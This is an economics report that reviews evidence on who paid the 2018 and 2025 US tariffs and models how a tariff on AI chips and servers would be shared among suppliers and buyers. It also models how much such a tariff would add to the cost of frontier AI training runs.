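These studies are not fully independent, because nearly all of them use the same customs records and make similar comparisons. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's estimate of 90% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so full pass-through is within the margin of error. The results also depend somewhat on the controls. When Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal also controlled for everything that changed in each exporting country from quarter to quarter, their estimate fell to 80%. Ahn and colleagues got about 82% with their strictest controls. Those controls remove much of the variation in the 2025 tariffs, which often applied one rate to most of a country's goods, so the lower estimates aren't necessarily better.

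The BLS indices provide a partial check, since changes in the mix of goods affect them differently. Gopinath and Neiman looked at seven countries and regions on which US tariffs rose by at least 5 percentage points. Tariffs on China rose by 28 points in the year to September 2025, but the ex-tariff price of Chinese goods fell by only 2.5%. For the other six, ex-tariff prices stayed flat or rose by up to 2%. After Gopinath and Neiman removed earlier price trends, average pass-through was 92%.

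The results by industry are much noisier. Across the sectors with large tariff increases, median pass-through was 97% and the mean was 83%. Estimates ranged from 134% for semiconductors and other electronic components to 44% for communications equipment and below zero for drinks. A figure above 100% or below zero usually means that something other than the tariff moved the price. The indices are therefore good evidence against large price cuts across the board, but they are too noisy to measure pass-through precisely for a single industry.

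### Do the largest suppliers absorb more?

Freund (2026), in *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, argues that most of these studies measure what happened to a typical trade relationship, which is a poor guide to what happened to a typical dollar of imports. An unweighted regression counts every combination of product and country equally, so a textile code with $300 of annual imports has as much influence as the $82 billion trade in passenger vehicles. More than half of US imports fall under 186 product codes, 1% of the total.

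Freund instead weighted each combination by its value before the tariffs, using data on 50 trading partners from September 2023 to January 2026. This gave a pass-through rate of 53%, so exporters absorbed 47% of the tariffs through lower prices. The same regression without weights gave a rate of more than 100%.

The largest suppliers account for most of the difference. The leading exporting country for a product typically provides about half of US imports of it. Freund finds that these countries absorbed 50–65% of the tariff, while countries with a market share of 3–4% or less absorbed nothing. For example, export prices of Chinese toys and dolls fell by 22% as the tariff rose by 28 points, according to a Freund column that WITA republished as *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*. A cut that large would almost completely cancel a new 28% duty. South Korean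 carmakers faced a 22-point increase and lowered their prices by 12%.

Gopinath and Neiman also ran weighted regressions, but their results don't support a figure as low as 53% for 2025. Weighting by import value reduced their estimate from about 94% to between 88% and 91%, depending on whether they controlled for exchange rates. The weighted estimates are imprecise, but the 95% confidence interval for the lower one goes down only to about 62%. Freund's data run four months longer, and exporters may have made more concessions in that time, but the concessions would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

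Toys are a useful test because both studies cover them. China supplied nearly 80% of US toy imports in 2024, so a 22% cut in Chinese prices should have lowered the average ex-tariff price by about 17%. The BLS index shows almost no change up to September 2025, which puts pass-through at about 100%. Freund's figure is a unit value, so one likely explanation for the difference is that American importers switched to cheaper toys. Durante and York note in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, a Tax Foundation article, that Freund's controls remove some changes of this kind but may not remove all.

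Gopinath and Neiman also tested whether pass-through is lower where a few countries dominate supply. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 1 when a single country supplies everything. Toys had the highest index of any sector, at 0.6, followed by car seats and interior trim, where Mexico supplies nearly 70% of imports. Both had pass-through of roughly 100%, about the same as most sectors with many suppliers. If dominant suppliers generally absorbed half or more of a tariff, the effect should have been easiest to see in these two sectors.

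An important limitation of both this test and Freund's study is that they measure market share by country. Thousands of competing Chinese toy factories therefore count as one dominant supplier, even though each may have little control over the price it charges.

*Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade* (Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues, 2025) uses confidential customs records that identify both the importer and the exporter to study the 2018 tariffs on materials, components and equipment that importers bought repeatedly from the same unrelated supplier. Average pass-through was 87%. When weighted by import value, the paper's model gave between 66% and 73%, because the largest buyers got the biggest price cuts. The estimates imply that pass-through would be about 20 percentage points lower for a company buying half of a supplier's output than for a very small customer of the same supplier.

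For 2018–2019, Gopinath and Neiman's weighted estimates are similar, at 64–67%. They weighted by 2024 trade values, which may have lowered the estimates, because exporters that cut their prices were more likely to still be selling a lot in the United States by then. Even so, two different methods suggest that buyers paid around two-thirds of the earlier tariffs on the largest trade flows. There is less evidence of such price cuts in 2025. Gopinath and Neiman think their higher estimates for that year probably reflect the shorter period they could study. If so, pass-through could still fall.

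### When buyers place smaller orders

Ganapati and Hottman (2026), in *Did Foreigners Pay America's Tariffs?*, accept that the prices US importers paid in 2018–2019 rose one-for-one with the tariffs, but argue that some of the increase came from lost quantity discounts. Exporters usually charge less per unit for large orders, and American importers placed smaller orders after the tariffs.

Customs data can show full pass-through even when an exporter has cut its prices. Suppose an exporter charges $100 a unit for an order of 1,000 and $104 for an order of 500. After a 10% tariff, it cuts both prices by 4%, to $96 and about $100. A buyer that used to order 1,000 units now orders 500, so its price before duty is still about $100 and it pays about $110 with duty. The data show full pass-through, but the buyer would have paid about $106 a unit if it had kept ordering 1,000.

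Using records of every US import transaction, Ganapati and Hottman estimate that the price for a given order size rose by 60% of the tariff. They calculate that buyers lost about $19 billion a year while the government collected an extra $29 billion, so buyers bore about 64 cents of each dollar in duties. Their calculation assumes that buyers who switched to smaller orders chose to do so. A buyer that was nearly indifferent between the larger and smaller order loses little by switching, even though its price per unit rises.

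The first version of the study, a Census Bureau working paper also called *Did Foreigners Pay America's Tariffs?* (2026), attributed quantity discounts to the lower cost of handling large transactions and concluded that exporters had reduced their profit margins. The abstract of the revised version drops that explanation and relies only on the existence of the discounts, which is a safer argument.

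The 100% figure is the one to use for what importers paid per unit after the 2018 tariffs, but 60% may be the better guide for a company that would keep placing large orders despite a tariff.

### Switching to cheaper suppliers

Buyers can also avoid part of a tariff by switching suppliers. Ahn and colleagues found that exporters left their prices unchanged in 2025, but the average ex-tariff price of a product still fell by about 0.6% for each 1% increase in its tariff. The 8-point rise in the average actual rate during 2025 would therefore have lowered the average ex-tariff price by about 5%.

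The two findings are compatible because importers changed where they bought. If Chinese lamps cost $20 and Vietnamese lamps cost $15, a tariff on China that leads American stores to buy more from Vietnam lowers the average price, even if no factory cuts its prices. About two-thirds of the decline in average import prices came from new, cheaper sources entering the US market and more expensive ones leaving it.

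Some of the cheaper goods were also lower in quality. To estimate the difference, Ahn and colleagues treated a country's ability to keep a large market share in 2023–2024 despite high prices as a sign of higher quality or stronger customer preference. After they adjusted for this, the price decline was smaller, and prices including duty clearly rose with tariffs, though by less than the full amount of the tariff. Importers' spending per unit alone would therefore understate the cost of the tariffs.

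Freund's result is also harder to interpret because unit values don't show whether a factory cut its price or the importer switched to a cheaper factory in the same country. Both save the importer money, but only in the first case did an exporter accept a lower price. A buyer that needs one specific product can't save money by switching factories.

Durante and York point out that trade within multinational companies creates another problem. A large share of US imports comes from foreign affiliates of American companies. If an affiliate lowers its price, a foreign exporter appears in the data to absorb the tariff, but the loss falls on an American company. These companies also set their own internal prices and have a reason to declare lower ones when tariffs rise, within the limits customs allows.

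### What happens after the first year

Exporters that hold their prices at first may cut them later. In 2020, Amiti, Redding and Weinstein re-examined the 2018 tariffs with another year of data. They found that American buyers were still paying nearly the full cost of most tariffs, but foreign steelmakers had cut their prices enough to bear close to half of the steel tariff. Gopinath and Neiman found no similar price cuts in the first months of the 2025 tariffs. Pass-through for primary metals, which include steel, was 95% up to September.

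The evidence is mixed on whether concessions grew gradually during 2025. Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues found that pass-through fell to 86% in November, which would fit a gradual increase. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found full pass-through after one month and 90% after a quarter, which also fits, but they could not rule out full pass-through when they looked at changes over a whole year.

Tariffs also raise the prices of goods made in the United States, but more slowly than they raise import prices. In an August 2026 study, Amiti and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the 2025 tariffs was passed on to import prices, almost all of it within a month. American manufacturers then faced higher costs for imported parts and less competition from imports. A 10% increase in the duty on parts and materials raised US producers' prices for consumer goods by about 2.6%, and a 10% duty on competing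 imports added another 0.7%. The effect of costlier parts was small at first and became clear only after nine to twelve months.

A company that switches to an American supplier may therefore still pay part of the tariff. Gopinath and Neiman calculate that the 2025 tariffs raised US manufacturers' costs by the same amount as a 1% tax on all their production spending would. For makers of heavy trucks, who use a lot of imported steel and parts, the equivalent tax was nearly 4%.

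Companies further down the supply chain also take time to adjust their prices. In a New York Fed survey that Liberty Street Economics (2026) published in July, nearly half of the businesses that had paid tariffs still planned to raise prices further to recover the cost, and some expected to wait six months or more.

Customers who buy from an intermediary can pay more because of a tariff than the government collects. Marginal Revolution's *Who Pays for Tariffs Along the Supply Chain?* (2025) describes a study of a large wine importer during the US tariffs on European wine of 2019–2021. European producers absorbed some of the tariff and the importer earned less on each bottle. But distributors and retailers increased their margins, and consumers paid more in higher prices than the government received in duties. The price increase for these customers can therefore exceed the pass-through at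 the border.

Refunds have complicated the question of who paid the 2025 tariffs. After the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026, the government began refunding the emergency tariffs to the importers that had paid them. Durante and York note that an importer whose foreign supplier had cut its price keeps that discount and also gets the duty back. The importer's customers have no automatic claim to the refund, even if they paid higher prices because of the tariff.

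## Who would bear a tariff on AI chips and servers?

American buyers would probably pay most of a broad US tariff on AI servers while the machines are scarce. If prices moved freely to balance supply and demand, however, sellers could bear more than half of it. No one has measured pass-through for AI servers directly because most have entered the United States duty-free, so estimates depend on theory and on how suppliers have reacted to other cost increases.

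### The pass-through formula

Gopinath and Neiman start with a foreign exporter that chooses its own price. For a small tariff, they derive

pass-through = 1 / (1 + Γ + Φ)

Γ (gamma) measures how much the exporter cuts its markup over cost when its product becomes more expensive relative to competing goods. If a 1% rise in the relative price leads the exporter to cut its markup by 0.25%, Γ is 0.25 and pass-through is 80%, provided Φ is zero. Exporters cut their markups when customers become more price-sensitive as the price rises, because keeping the old markup would lose them too many sales. If customers are equally price-sensitive at every price, Γ is zero.

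Φ (phi) measures how far the exporter's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, falls when a higher price reduces sales. It is the percentage change in marginal cost for each 1% change in output, multiplied by the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. If these two elasticities are 0.5 and 1, Φ is 0.5 and pass-through is 67%. A factory that can make any quantity at the same unit cost has a Φ of zero.

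For AI hardware, supply and demand push Φ in opposite directions. Chip factories are sold out, so the cost of producing each additional accelerator rises steeply, which makes Φ larger and pass-through lower. But AI companies have no close substitute for accelerators and may not cut their orders much, which makes Φ smaller and pass-through higher. They could buy AMD's chips or Google's TPUs instead of Nvidia's, but nearly all of these also come from TSMC, and a broad tariff would cover them too.

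The formula leaves out this last effect because it describes a small exporter whose rivals' prices don't change. In their appendix, Gopinath and Neiman add a term for the industry's overall price level, equal to (Γ + Φ)/(1 + Γ + Φ) times the change in that level. If a tariff raised the price of every competing product by the full amount, the two terms would add up to 100% pass-through, whatever the values of Γ and Φ. The longer formula still doesn't account for AI companies buying less hardware of every kind, so it can't fully describe a tariff on the whole market.

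### What Nvidia's 75% margin implies

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of products, so a product that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25. Nvidia could offset a 25% tariff by cutting the price to $80, which the tariff would bring back to $100, and its gross margin would still be about 69%. Nvidia can therefore afford to absorb a tariff, but it might not choose to.

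Suppose Nvidia had spare capacity and set whatever price earned it the most. If the buyer pays P including duty, Nvidia receives P/1.25 and its profit on each unit is

P/1.25 − $25 = (P − $31.25)/1.25

The tariff therefore works like a 25% increase in production cost, from $25 to $31.25, combined with a tax on profit. The tax on profit takes the same proportion at every price, so only the extra $6.25 in production cost gives Nvidia a reason to change its price. How much of that $6.25 Nvidia would add to the price depends on how demand responds.

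| Nvidia's response to $6.25 of extra cost | Buyer pays, with duty | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half of it (demand is a straight line) | $103.13 | 12.5% |
| Adds all of it | $106.25 | 25% |
| Adds four times as much (price sensitivity is constant) | $125.00 | 100% |

All three rows are consistent with a 75% margin, so the margin alone isn't enough to tell who would bear the tariff. The calculation also treats Nvidia's average cost as its marginal cost.

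Nvidia's response to rising memory prices gives a rough idea of how it handles higher costs. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that expensive memory would push the gross margin down to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected it to settle at 72–73% in the following fiscal year, once price increases took effect. By November, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for that year, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

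At an unchanged price of $100, a margin of 71.5% implies a cost of $28.50. If Nvidia then raised its price by $3.50, the same amount its cost had risen, its margin would be about 72.5%, the middle of Kress's range. The lower margin is therefore what one would expect if Nvidia absorbed the increase for a few months and then passed it on dollar for dollar, so it doesn't mean that Nvidia will keep absorbing the cost of memory. Kress also expected memory to become even more expensive, in which case Nvidia would have to raise its price by more than a dollar for each dollar of extra cost to reach 72–73%.

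This is weak evidence about tariffs. Nvidia is introducing a new generation of products, Vera Rubin, at the same time, which also affects its margin. And more expensive memory raises the cost of every accelerator Nvidia sells, whereas a US tariff applies only to those that enter the United States.

Nvidia has no spare capacity, but the estimate that dollar-for-dollar pricing would put tariff pass-through at only 25% assumes it has some. When Nvidia can't make more chips, selling one to an American buyer means not selling it to someone else, so the relevant cost is what the other customer would have paid. If a buyer in Japan would pay $100, Nvidia has little reason to accept $80 in the United States.

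### A two-region example

The following example is an original calculation, not an estimate from the literature. It divides the world into the United States and everywhere else, with one global market for accelerators. Let

- η be the supply elasticity, the percentage increase in output when the ex-tariff price rises by 1%;
- ε be the demand elasticity, the percentage fall in purchases when the buyer's price rises by 1%;
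- s be the US share of world demand;
- τ be a small US tariff, and p the resulting percentage change in the world ex-tariff price.

Supply changes by ηp. Buyers abroad face only the change in the world price, so their demand changes by −εp. American buyers also pay the tariff, so theirs changes by −ε(p + τ). The market balances when

ηp = −εs(p + τ) − ε(1 − s)p

Solving for p gives

p = −εsτ/(η + ε)

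The price to American buyers changes by p + τ, so pass-through is 1 − εs/(η + ε). If the United States were the only market (s = 1), this would reduce to Gopinath and Neiman's formula with Γ = 0 and Φ = ε/η.

The table uses s = 0.7 and ε = 1. The 70% share is an assumption about where the machines run, regardless of who owns them. The pass-through column uses the formula for a small tariff, while the other columns give the full effect of a 25% tariff when both elasticities are constant.

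| Supply | Pass-through | US price, with duty | Price abroad | US purchases | Purchases abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (η = 0) | 30% | +7.5% | −14% | −7% | +16% |
| Partly responsive (η = 0.5) | 53% | +13% | −10% | −12% | +11% |
| Fully elastic | 100% | +25% | 0% | −20% | 0% |

When supply is fixed, sellers have to find buyers for the same number of accelerators as before the tariff. American companies order fewer, so the world price falls until buyers abroad take the rest. Those buyers gain because they pay the lower price without the tariff. When supply is fully elastic, manufacturers cut production instead and the world price doesn't change.

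With fixed supply, pass-through is 1 − s, where s is the US share of the market, and does not depend on the demand elasticity. A larger US share lowers pass-through because sellers have fewer other places to send the chips. When supply responds to price, the demand elasticity matters too. With a supply elasticity (η) of 0.5, pass-through is 65% if the demand elasticity (ε) is 0.5 and 44% if it is 2.

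The example assumes that sellers charge the same pre-duty price everywhere, that the tariff covers every accelerator used in the United States, and that American and foreign buyers are equally price-sensitive. It also leaves out US production and the possibility that American companies would respond by building data centers abroad.

The least certain assumption is that buyers abroad could take more chips. In some countries they would need a US export licence, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the August call that customers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. If foreign buyers couldn't use any more accelerators and supply were fixed, sellers would have to cut the price enough to cancel the whole tariff. If foreign buyers would take any number at the current price, sellers would have no reason to offer Americans a discount, and pass-through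 would be 100%. Foreign demand seems strong. Nvidia said that its sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional cloud companies, had more than tripled in a year.

Who bears the tariff also depends on how much time suppliers have to adjust. Chipmakers can't add much capacity within a few months, but they can over several years, so pass-through in this example would start near 30% and rise. Pass-through of the 2018 steel tariff instead fell over time, as foreign steelmakers made larger price concessions. Rapid growth in chip output doesn't by itself make supply elastic, because η includes only the part of that growth that responds to price.

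### What changes if Nvidia rations its chips

In the two-region example, the price adjusts until supply equals demand, but Nvidia seems to charge less than that price. On the August call, Nvidia said customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double in the next fiscal year, while supply would allow growth of only about 70%. It expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year, in January 2028. If those forecasts are right, demand will exceed supply by about 18% (2.0 ÷ 1.7). The true gap may be smaller, since customers have a reason to exaggerate their needs during a shortage.

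When customers are already waiting for chips, a tariff can shorten the queue without lowering the seller's price. Under the assumptions above, a 25% tariff would reduce worldwide demand at Nvidia's existing price by 14%, from about 118 accelerators for every 100 available to about 101. Nvidia could still sell everything it made at that price, so pass-through would be 100% even though supply was fixed. Foreign buyers would wait less but pay the same price. Nvidia would have to start cutting its price only if the tariff exceeded about 27%.

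American companies would keep buying in this case because the chips are worth more to them than Nvidia charges. A company that pays $100 for hardware it values at $130 would still buy it at $125, but the government would collect $25 of the company's $30 benefit.

Nvidia might still absorb some of the tariff to protect its relationships with large customers. Several of them, including OpenAI, are designing their own accelerators, and Nvidia wouldn't want to encourage that. But a broad tariff would also cover those chips if they were made in Asia, so it wouldn't make them cheaper relative to Nvidia's.

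The shortage of AI chips is the main reason to expect pass-through much closer to 100% than to 30% in 2027. A supplier cuts its price to protect its sales, and Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. Freund's finding that dominant suppliers absorbed much of the 2025 tariffs, up to 70% according to the column on WITA, is a reason to expect lower pass-through, since Taiwan is a dominant supplier of AI hardware. If the shortage ended before manufacturers could adjust production to a lower price, the market would look more like the fixed-supply case, and Nvidia would have to absorb more of the tariff.

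### Direct evidence on chip and server prices

The 25% tariff applies to some AI chips, most clearly the H200s that Nvidia ships to China through the United States. In the quarter ending in July 2026, these chips brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue, and Nvidia said they lowered its overall gross margin.

Nvidia's gross margin would probably have fallen whether it absorbed the tariff or passed it on, so a lower margin doesn't show that it absorbed the tariff. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and sold for $100 before the tariff. If Nvidia passed the tariff on by charging $125 and paying $25 in duty, its profit would still be $75, but its gross margin would fall to 60% because revenue now includes the duty. If it absorbed the tariff by keeping the total price at $100 and paying $20 of that in duty, the margin would be 55%. Both are well below Nvidia's usual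 75%. The H200 is also an older product and may sell for less than it once did, which would lower its margin too.

Import price indices cover far more trade, but they group AI hardware with other goods or leave it out. Gopinath and Neiman found 134% pass-through for semiconductors and other electronic components, but the tariff on these goods rose by only 7.0 percentage points, so their ex-tariff price was about 2.4% above its earlier trend. Strong demand for chips could easily explain an increase that small. Each 1% change in price unrelated to the tariff shifts the pass-through estimate by 14 percentage points.

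The 44% figure for communications equipment comes from a tariff increase of 9.7 points and an ex-tariff price about 5.4% below trend. Gopinath and Neiman's two alternative methods give similar figures, 36% and 40%, so the result doesn't depend on how they adjusted for earlier price trends. The result may reflect real discounts by exporters, but the category includes mobile phones as well as networking gear, so it is a poor guide to the switches in a training cluster. Computer manufacturing, which includes servers, isn't among the 44 sectors they studied.

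Their figures for Taiwan are more geographically relevant, but no more precise. Pass-through for all Taiwanese goods was 115% using the raw price change and 88% after adjusting for the earlier trend. Taiwan's servers were exempt from the new tariffs, but a rise in their price would still have raised measured pass-through.

Customs data do cover servers separately, but their unit values are nearly useless as prices. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from CCIA, a technology-industry association that opposes these tariffs, reports that the number of servers and similar machines imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell by a further 24% from a year earlier but total value more than doubled, so the average value per machine rose at least 2.6 times.

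CCIA concludes that servers are becoming more expensive and warns that taxing them could start a price spiral. The numbers don't show that the price of a given machine has risen this much, because a customs unit in 2019 was usually an ordinary server, while one in 2026 may be a whole rack with dozens of accelerators. By Nvidia's figures, a Vera Rubin system processes 30 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation. An AI company could pay far more per machine but less per unit of computation.

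Such changes would obscure any effect of a tariff. A 25% duty raises the buyer's price by 25% if it is fully passed on, while the average value of a Mexican server rose by more than 160% in a year with hardly any duty. To measure pass-through, economists would need prices for the same configuration before and after a tariff, preferably from invoices to both American and foreign buyers.

### How the burden would be divided

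In April 2025, Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research gave the example of a server that sells for $400,000, including $280,000 for its GPUs. Malik's *Why AI is at “Tariff” risk* quotes him asking whether buyers could pay the chip designer separately and owe duty only on the remaining $120,000. A 25% tariff would then be $30,000, instead of $100,000 on the whole server. The “assist” rule largely prevents this.

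The companies in the supply chain would have to cut the server's pre-duty price by 20%, or $80,000, to offset the $100,000 duty. If Nvidia made the whole cut, the price of its GPUs would fall from $280,000 to $200,000. At a production cost of $70,000, a quarter of the original price, Nvidia's gross margin on them would be 65%. The suppliers of everything else would have to give up two-thirds of their revenue from the server to make the same cut.

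#### Assemblers

Foxconn, Wistron and other contract manufacturers could absorb very little of a tariff. They typically have gross margins below 10%, so a 20% price cut would mean selling at a loss. They would have to pass the duty on to their customers or persuade Nvidia to charge less.

Assemblers could still face higher financing costs. Gopinath and Neiman note that US customs typically collects duty within ten days of a shipment's arrival, while a customer may take 60 days to pay. Borrowing $100,000 to cover the duty for the 50 days in between would cost about $1,100 at 8% interest. That is less than 0.3% of the server's price, but a noticeable part of an assembler's profit. A company that imports billions of dollars of servers each quarter would also need much larger credit lines.

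#### TSMC and the memory makers

TSMC has much higher margins than the assemblers, but little reason to lower its prices while its factories are full. A tariff would hurt it only if accelerator orders fell below what it could produce, or if Nvidia could negotiate a discount. Nvidia has no comparable alternative to TSMC for making its most advanced chips, which limits its bargaining power.

The memory makers are in a similar position for now. Nvidia has accepted large price increases from them during the memory shortage, so it probably couldn't make them pay for a tariff while the shortage lasts. But if a tariff reduced worldwide demand enough to end the shortage, memory prices could fall quickly, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would then bear part of the cost.

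Nvidia could bear more of an unexpected tariff at first, because it has promised to buy components and can't easily cut those orders when its own sales fall. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its suppliers would bear more of the tariff as their contracts came up for renewal.

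#### Nvidia and the United States as a whole

If Nvidia cut its GPU prices by $80,000 per server, the declared value of a server imported from Taiwan would fall from $400,000 to $320,000. In customs data, foreign exporters would appear to have absorbed the entire tariff, but the loss would fall on Nvidia, a California company. If the customs value were based on an earlier sale that didn't include Nvidia's profit, the price cut might not appear in the import data.

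One of the main economic arguments for tariffs is weaker when the seller is Nvidia, an American company. A large country can gain from a tariff if foreign sellers lower their prices, because the government then collects revenue partly at their expense. A price cut by Nvidia doesn't produce the same national gain, since it mostly moves money from an American company to the US government. For the 2025 tariffs overall, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that whether Americans gained or lost on balance depended on whether foreign sellers had lowered their prices, which couldn't be determined from the data.

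The fixed-supply case from the two-region example shows how much this matters. For every $100 that companies worldwide spent on accelerators before a 25% tariff,

- the US government would collect about $14 in duty;
- sellers would lose about $14 in revenue;
- American buyers would be about $5 worse off;
- foreign buyers would be about $4.50 better off.

The United States would gain about $9 if all the sellers were foreign and lose about $5 if they were all American, with nearly all of that loss going to buyers in other countries. It would gain overall only if American companies bore less than about 64% of the sellers' loss, which is doubtful because Nvidia earns a large share of the profit in each server.

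#### Cloud companies and AI developers

The company that buys the servers pays whatever part of a tariff its suppliers don't absorb. The sales contract determines who pays first. A seller that agreed to a price including delivery and duty bears a new tariff until the contract ends, while a buyer that agreed to handle customs pays it immediately. These terms could matter for a long time, because Amazon's cloud division plans to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, and a tariff could take effect when many of them have been ordered but not delivered.

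The largest cloud companies could probably absorb higher server prices for a while, since Nvidia described their profit margins as growing. They may also have to, because the cloud industry has more than $2 trillion of contracted work that it hasn't yet delivered, and companies can't pass on a tariff where those contracts fix the price. Smaller cloud companies that buy servers with borrowed money would find it harder to absorb the increase.

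Nvidia could bear some of its customers' losses. It has begun guaranteeing a minimum income for some smaller cloud companies in exchange for a share of their revenue above that level. If a tariff reduced such a company's profits or led its customers to rent less, Nvidia could receive less or have to pay under the guarantee. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers, so it would share in their losses even if it passed the entire tariff on to them.

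A tariff would raise costs for some AI developers sooner than others. Google would pay more as soon as it imported hardware for its own TPU clusters. Fixed-price contracts would delay the increase for developers that rent, but frontier developers keep adding capacity, so many would pay the higher price on new machines well before their older contracts ended.

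## How much would a tariff add to the cost of a frontier training run?

A 25% tariff on all imported AI hardware would add about 7–12% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, depending on how much of the tariff suppliers absorbed. This assumes that hardware makes up 60% of the cost and that 90% of the hardware is imported. No such tariff exists yet, and most AI servers enter the United States duty-free. The duties that data centers do pay, mainly on metals, power equipment and cooling, probably add less than 2% to the cost.

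### What a training run costs

Chips and servers outlast a training run, so analysts usually charge the run only for the share of their value that it uses up, a method called amortization. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that accelerators lose about 28% of their value each year as better chips come out. They estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost about $40 million in depreciation and electricity.

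A tariff would add far more to the upfront cost of the hardware than to the cost of a single training run. If 90% of the hardware used to train GPT-4 had faced a 25% tariff that the buyer paid in full, the buyer would have needed another $180 million up front. Only about $8 million of that would have counted toward the final training run, and the rest would have counted toward the other work the machines did over their lifetimes.

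For frontier models released up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that accelerators made up an average of 44% of the cost of the final training run. The rest of the server made up 29%, networking between servers 17% and energy 9%. These figures leave out staff and the data-center building. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, they also estimated the cost of the whole development process, including experiments and researchers' pay. Hardware made up 47–65% of that cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

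The shares are approximate because Cottier and colleagues assumed that networking always took 19% of hardware spending and based the split between accelerators and the rest of the server on only three price comparisons.

A newer estimate includes the building. *The finances of AI*, from Epoch AI, where several of the people behind the earlier estimate work, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. It assumes that a large US cloud company owns the data center and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Spreading the upfront costs over the useful lives of the building and equipment, and adding a return for investors, gives a total of about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of this.

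Using Epoch AI's inputs, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. The data center uses 71% of its one-gigawatt capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14% to that, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Component | Final run, models to 2023 | Whole development, four models to 2023 | Yearly cost of an AI data center, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | 73% | 47–65%, with networking | 60% |
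| Networking | 17% | Included above | 29%, with the building |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | Not counted | Not counted | Included above |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% | 7% |
| Research staff | Not counted | 29–49% | Not counted |
| Maintenance, taxes and other running costs | Not counted | Not counted | About 4% |

Hardware's share of the cost depends heavily on how long the machines last. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, while the building and electricity cost the same in both cases. So the more often a company replaces its servers, the larger the share of its spending that goes to goods a tariff would cover.

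The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it didn't release. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of research computing spending. A tariff also raises the cost of experiments and other development work, so counting only the final run could understate the extra cost of a new model by a factor of four to ten.

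### A $1 billion example

A simple formula gives the effect of a tariff on a run that uses the same hardware for the same length of time:

cost increase = hardware share × imported share × tariff rate × pass-through

Our example is a run that costs $1 billion, which is more than any run so far if the available estimates are right. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to show that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put it at about $400 million. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion in 2027. Their individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or four, so a $1 billion run may already have happened.

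Suppose hardware makes up 60% of the cost, 90% of the hardware is imported and the tariff is 25%. If the buyer bears the whole tariff, the cost rises by

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 13.5%, or $135 million.

The tariff would raise the cost of the run by 12.4%, or $124 million, at 92% pass-through, which is Gopinath and Neiman's published estimate for the 2025 tariffs. The increase would be 7.2%, or $72 million, at Freund's estimate of 53%. Sellers have little reason to cut prices during a chip shortage, so the higher figure is the better guide for 2027. If supply were completely fixed and prices moved freely, pass-through might be only 30%, and the run would cost about 4% more.

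The answer changes a lot with the other inputs:

| Assumption changed | Increase at 92% pass-through | Increase at 53% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Hardware is 47% of the cost | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Hardware is 90% of the cost | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| 80% of the hardware is imported | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| The tariff is 10% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Customs values the hardware at 40% of what the buyer pays | 5.0% | 2.9% |

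The 47% case is the low end of Cottier and colleagues' range for whole development projects. The share was probably lowest for Gemini Ultra, because Google's own TPUs cost it less than accelerators bought from Nvidia would have. The 90% case is their average for a final run, excluding staff and building costs. Both are valid, but an estimate that a tariff adds 19% to "the cost of training" and an estimate of 10% may differ only in which costs they count.

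Including a company's other expenses lowers the percentage further. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Research computing was therefore 59% of Anthropic's spending excluding the cost of running models for customers. The same share was 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai. If servers make up 60% of the cost of computing, they were about 35% of Anthropic's spending, again excluding the cost of running models for customers. A 25% tariff would then have raised that spending by about 7% at 92% pass-through, or 4% at 53%. These figures slightly underestimate the effect on the cost of model development, because "everything else" includes costs such as sales and administration.

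The amounts are still large because computing budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 12.4% increase would add about $5 billion a year, although much of that computing is used to serve customers rather than to train models.

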